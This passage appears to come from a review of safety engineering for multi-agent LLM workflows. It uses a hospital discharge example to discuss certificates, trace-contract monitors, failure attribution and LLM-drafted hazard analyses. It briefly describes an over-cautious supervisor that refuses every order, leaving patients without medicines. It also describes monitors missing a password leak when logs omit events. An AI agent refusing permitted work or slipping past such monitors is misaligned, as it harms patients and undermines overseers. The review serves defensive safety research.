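Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. A coding agent with a command line, for example, may have only one tool, but that tool can read a file, delete a database or publish a password. A rule for "run command" would either allow too much or stop ordinary work. This limitation is serious because coding is probably where level 3 workflows are most common. Developers can isolate the agent and attach conditions to actions that reach outside its environment, such as publishing code, but they have to find all of those actions.

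New tools can also add actions that were not in the analysis. The MCP registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in 39 days, or about 195 a day, according to Afsar. If a helper found a tool for faxing prescriptions to an outside pharmacy, the conditions on the hospital's own pharmacy tool would no longer cover every order.

The hospital could let the orchestrator create helpers but give only the supervisor the passwords for all outgoing tools. The set of agents could then change without changing the list of consequential actions. The hospital would also have to review new read-only tools, because they could still cause problems, for example by supplying an outdated dosing guideline.

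### The cost of refusing

A supervisor that refused every order would satisfy the rule against unchecked orders, but patients would go home without their medicines. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their architecture, where a sufficiently cautious layer could block everything. Gu and Zhu partly address this by requiring that a run can always finish, but they count handing the task to a person as finishing, so the hospital would need a doctor who could take over if the record system failed.

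A stricter supervisor can cause fewer refusals. In Gu and Zhu's example, the agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order, but after the tests it tends to request deployment before the scan is done. If it does so 98% of the time, this adds about 24 refusals per run on average. Forcing the scan to come first reduces that to about one. To choose this order, the supervisor needs an estimate of how the agent tends to behave. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, but in another example it raises the expected number of calls to the model from 2 to 100.

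The conditions on "send order" could cause a similar problem for a very sick patient. If the record gains a new entry every ten minutes and the workflow takes fifteen minutes to read it and check the order, every approval is out of date before the orchestrator can use it. The hospital could require a new check only after relevant entries, such as a kidney result or an allergy, but a clinician would have to decide which entries matter for each medicine.

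## Can the analysis be repeated while the system runs?

Software can repeat part of a hazard analysis during a run. It can combine evidence that engineers prepared for each agent beforehand and check a trace against rules people wrote. Searching for new hazards is harder. Language models can suggest some within minutes, but people have had to throw out many of them, and an orchestrator may act before anyone reads the suggestions.

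### Certificates that software combines

Engineers of self-adaptive systems can analyse each part at design time and have software combine the results at runtime for whichever parts are present. This is a compromise between analysing every configuration in advance and redoing the whole analysis after every change.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are one way to do this. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) explain them with a tractor and a round baler, a machine that rolls cut grass into bales. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering. The machines may come from different makers, so nobody can analyse every pairing. With 20 tractors, 30 balers and 10 optional sensors, there would be 6,000 combinations but only 60 products to certify.

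A ConSert has four elements:

- A guarantee is a safety property that the machine offers, such as not moving off by itself from a standstill.
- A demand is a property that the machine needs from another machine.
- Runtime evidence is a yes-or-no check of the current situation, such as whether the GPS position is far from any houses.
- A Boolean function, built from AND and OR, determines which demands and evidence are enough for the guarantee.

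Experts issue the certificate at design time, after reviewing the safety argument behind it. When the farmer connects the machines, software starts with those that need nothing from the others, works out what they can guarantee, and passes the results up until it reaches the baling application. A certificate can have several levels, so if the conditions for full automation don't hold, the baler may still run without automated steering.

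### A new agent joins the discharge workflow

Suppose the hospital issues a certificate for sending orders, with three levels:

| Level | What the workflow may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the order automatically | A certified agent calculated the dose AND another certified agent checked it AND both used the latest version of the record |
| 2 | Send the order once the ward doctor approves it | The dose comes from the latest version of the record AND a doctor is available |
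| 3 | Prepare a draft | None |

The helper looking for a substitute medicine has no certificate, which rules out level 1. Its copy of the kidney result goes out of date during the search, so when it tries to send its order, the dose is based on an old version of the record. Level 2 therefore fails too, and the helper can only prepare a draft. If it requests the record again and recalculates the dose, the order can go to the doctor.

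The certificate prevents the accident because someone thought to include the record's version. Diemert and Weber note in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* that the design-time half of such methods usually relies on FMEA or fault trees. These could miss the blood test case, so the hospital would do better to take the certificate's conditions from an STPA.

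Software can assemble fault trees in a similar way. In a component fault tree, each part has its own small tree, with connections for the failures it receives from other parts and those it passes on. When the helper joins, software could connect a standard helper tree to the rest and recalculate the risk. If the helper gets 2% of doses wrong, like the dosing agent, the risk is the same as in the earlier tree, 0.004 without the independent check and 0.0004 with it. With a limit of one wrong dose per 1,000 discharges, the software could immediately block a direct connection from the helper to the pharmacy.

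The 2% is the weak point because it is a guess about an untested agent. Engineers of ordinary control software can get the structure of the fault tree from the software's design, and *ArChes* (2021) presents a way to generate component fault trees automatically from function charts. A helper has only instructions and a language model, not a function chart.

### What would an agent have to guarantee about itself?

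A language model agent won't always calculate the right dose, so any guarantee about it would have to be a probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues define such a guarantee with three numbers, *p*, δ and *k*. With probability at least *p*, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session. Also with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies drops below 1 − δ, it recovers within *k* steps. For the dosing agent, a hard rule could be never to return a dose without a unit, and a soft rule could be to explain each change of dose.

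To show with 95% confidence that an agent keeps its hard rules in at least 99% of sessions, the hospital would need about 300 test sessions without a violation. It could collect these for the four permanent agents, but the orchestrator created the helper only a minute ago. Even if the hospital ran 300 sessions in parallel, it would need test cases with known answers for a task that has just been defined. The helper's description of its own reliability would not be evidence, because it would only be more generated text.

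The hospital could instead certify a template for helpers, with a fixed model, set of tools and rule about rereading the record. The orchestrator would fill in only the task. Software can enforce the limits on tools and the rereading rule, so those guarantees would hold for every helper, but the template couldn't guarantee that a helper does its task well.

Guarantees for individual agents weaken when they are combined. Four agents that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed at least 96% of the time, however their failures are related, because the failures add up to at most 4%. If each succeeds only 75% of the time, the same reasoning gives no guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a statistical model of how the failures are related is wrong, more data can narrow the estimate around the wrong value, so the hospital would become more confident in a false guarantee.

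Guarantees also go out of date when a provider changes a model. There is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating agentic systems. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with behaviour, while only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time.

### Checking traces against contracts

Another option is to watch what the agents do instead of predicting it. A trace contract is a rule, such as "no order without an approval", that software can check against a trace. In the framework that Paduraru and colleagues propose, contracts apply to single steps or whole traces, and software finds the first step that breaks one. A separate control can allow, rewrite or block an action. Paduraru and colleagues had not yet reported any test results.

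Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested a system of this kind in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. For the hospital, the assumption could be that the record system returns current results, and the guarantee could be that the orchestrator sends no order without an approval. If the record system returns old results, the software reports a failed assumption, so the hospital knows to fix the record system and not the agent.

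The software turns each contract into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them after each tool call. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Across four benchmarks, the system was competitive with language model judges and other safeguards, and it was orders of magnitude faster when checking calls during a run.

The software can block an order that lacks an approval, but blocking doesn't help when a required cancellation is never sent. If the doctor cancels the discharge and the orchestrator doesn't tell the pharmacy, the contract stays open because the orchestrator might still send the message. The software records a violation only when the run ends, perhaps after the patient has left. Adding a deadline to the contract, such as "within three steps", would let the software detect the problem earlier.

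*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a test of whether monitors apply their rules correctly. Two separate programs checked 18 traces of medical evacuation missions, and both flagged the same six of 32 time points. Each check took microseconds, excluding language model and network time. The comparison also revealed that the researchers had misplaced events in the exported log.

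That kind of error matters because one run can produce several reasonable logs. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that hands a resource to another agent. In the hospital, the resource could be the right to send orders, and a contract could require that only one agent hold it at a time. If the log records that the orchestrator gave it up before the helper started, the run satisfies the contract, but if the log records this after the helper finished, the same run breaks the contract.

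A log can also leave out the dangerous event. If it records only that an agent read and sent emails, a monitor won't notice that the agent leaked a password in between. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding any kind of action that the rules don't explicitly allow. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on recorded attacks and likewise concluded that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rules can express.

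Even with a perfect log, a contract covers only hazards that someone has already thought of. Contracts can therefore enforce the results of a hazard analysis during a run, but they don't repeat the search for hazards.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

Traces could still improve the analysis if they showed what caused past failures, because FMEA needs causes and failure rates, and a fault tree needs basic events. Failure attribution means finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run.

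Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the first benchmark for automatically finding which agent and which step caused a failure, using 184 failures from 127 systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). They call an error decisive if correcting it, and continuing correctly from there, would have made the run succeed, and they choose the earliest if there are several. Their best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while their best for finding the step was right only 14.2%.

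Two studies from 2026 did better:

| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 failures, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same study | Full traces and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 2025 benchmark, hand-built systems | 77.6% | 29.3% |
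| The same study | 2025 benchmark, automatically generated systems | 76.8% | 52.0% |

When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs from the traces, accuracy at finding the right step fell from 30% to 19%. A hospital that strips its traces to protect privacy would face the same problem. The study's best results also assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task, which nobody knows yet during a discharge. Without that answer, the method that could rerun the system found the right agent in 60.6% of cases and the right step in 27.6%.

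People find the task hard too. The three experts who labelled the 2025 benchmark spent about 84 hours on it, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

A failure may have more than one cause, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose the dosing agent calculates an overdose and the interaction-check agent approves it. Correcting either mistake would protect the patient, so both are decisive. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the dosing agent because it acted first. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching, so they would select the interaction-check agent. A fault tree would put both mistakes under an AND gate, which is more useful to the hospital because it shows two places to intervene.

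If the order contains both an overdose and a medicine to which the patient is allergic, correcting either mistake alone wouldn't save the patient, so neither is decisive on its own. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. Their method improved accuracy at finding the right step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. They also note that earlier methods found the right step in about 15% of traces with ten steps, but in almost none with close to 100. In the blood test case, where every agent did its job, any rule that has to blame an agent would mislead the hospital.

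Attribution is therefore not reliable enough to fill in an FMEA automatically. If it finds the right agent two times in three, about a third of failures would end up in the wrong agent's rows, making the occurrence scores wrong. An engineer could still use it to decide which part of a long trace to read first. Software can also count some events without assigning blame, such as the orchestrator skipping the check.

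### Can language models redo the analysis?

*DEIS* (2021), which covers work on a broader form of safety certificate, describes moving hazard analysis itself to runtime as "today hardly conceivable". Language models have made it conceivable because they can draft an analysis whenever the workflow changes.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* seems well suited to repeating the analysis while the system runs. Ordinary code lists every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and a language model has to fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. A helper that adds three commands would create only 12 new entries. But the old entries would also need to be rechecked, because the orchestrator's order for a blood pressure medicine becomes dangerous once a helper can order a substitute.

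The researchers had models use the tool to analyse its own design, then ran a keyword search on the results for 21 principles of good analysis and eight for governing the tool, such as logging every call. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governance principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Because the search only checked whether a principle was present, the scores don't measure whether the analysis was right.

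The number of unsafe control actions the tool listed also depended on the model. On three ordinary systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. A hospital that switched models could get a very different analysis of the same workflow, though the longer list isn't necessarily better. The researchers also report that one of their early findings, a jump in coverage with the strongest instructions, disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled settings.

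A DeepSeek model returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The log shows that they were incomplete, but during a run, someone reading only the result could mistake an unfinished answer for the absence of a hazard. The hospital should treat such entries as unsafe until someone completes them.

Better evidence that models can find new problems comes from radiotherapy. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) studied software that plans radiation treatment. Experts had already analysed the software, and one earlier FMEA had listed 290 failure modes. Four language models then proposed 190. The team discarded 44 of these as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

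Three of the 79 had a risk priority number above 125, the team's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibilities. The highest, at 360, was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software or a colleague had done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found this kind of problem plausible, although they had safeguards against it.

The models were much worse at scoring. Their average risk priority number for the 79 failure modes was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they gave higher scores for severity and difficulty of detection. If a hospital let such scores decide whether a helper could act, it could block many harmless helpers. Experts would also have no time during a run to remove the 111 unsuitable suggestions.

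### How a machine's draft can narrow the search

A person could review the model's draft before the helper acts, but Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the draft itself can make the review worse, in four ways:

- Engineers look for hazards that fit the categories in the draft.
- They spend most of their time checking it. Siddique estimates 60% to 70%, which leaves 30% to 40% for their own search.
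- They doubt hazards that the model didn't mention, and may drop them.
- Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique treats these four effects as multiplying. If each one made an engineer find a fifth fewer hazards, the engineer would find 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the usual number. The model would still contribute its own findings, but it might miss the same hazards that the engineer no longer looks for.

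Siddique doesn't test this theory on safety engineers, but supports it with evidence from earlier studies. In one, a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA.

Siddique recommends choosing carefully how people and the model divide the work. They can work separately and then compare results, people can finish their own analysis before asking the model to find gaps, or the model can do only formatting and other supporting tasks. The radiotherapy study resembles the second approach, because the models added to analyses that experts had already done. During a run, there is usually no time for people to go first, so the hospital would have to let the model draft and a person review, which is the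 arrangement that worries Siddique most.

The hospital could limit the damage by letting the model's analysis remove permissions but never grant them. *RegenHarness* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots, where a planner can add a restriction but can't remove one from a lower safety layer. The software would hold any order the model flagged as a possible double order, and the conditions from the design-time analysis would still apply if the model found nothing.

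### When the analysis finishes too late

An analysis can protect the patient only if it finishes before the pharmacy supplies the medicine. A monitor that takes microseconds can run before every call, but a language model may take minutes to draft an STPA, and a new helper could send its order in that time.

Creating a helper therefore has to trigger the analysis, and the helper has to wait for the result before it does anything irreversible. While it waits, it can still read records and prepare drafts. Diemert and Weber's Type III adaptations have the same requirement.

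Waiting for each analysis to finish can create a queue. If an analysis takes five minutes and the orchestrator creates a helper every two minutes, there will be 30 helpers after an hour but only 12 finished analyses. Running the analyses in parallel clears the queue, but the workflow still gains two or three helpers during each one. The software should record which agents and permissions an analysis covers, and reject the result if they have changed in a way that affects it. The hospital could also limit how many helpers have access to the pharmacy at once.

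The workflow also needs something safe to do while it waits or if the analysis fails. A robot can often stop. In *Planning to Stop* (2026), a robot can safely abandon a plan by emergency braking, as long as the earlier checks also cover the braking. *RegenHarness* blocks an action if information needed for safety is missing. *Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a separate safety system that can intervene when a robot's other software misbehaves, but developers still have to define the safe states and how the robot recovers.

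In a hospital, where an order on hold can mean a missed dose, the fallback would be a doctor who takes over the case. The hospital has to plan this at design time and leave the doctor enough time to act. Suppose a patient needs a blood thinner by 6:00, and the doctor needs 30 minutes to prescribe it and get it from the pharmacy, so the software must hand over the case by 5:30. If the orchestrator creates a helper at 5:20 and the analysis takes 15 minutes, the result will arrive at 5:35, which is too late, so the software should call the doctor at 5:20.
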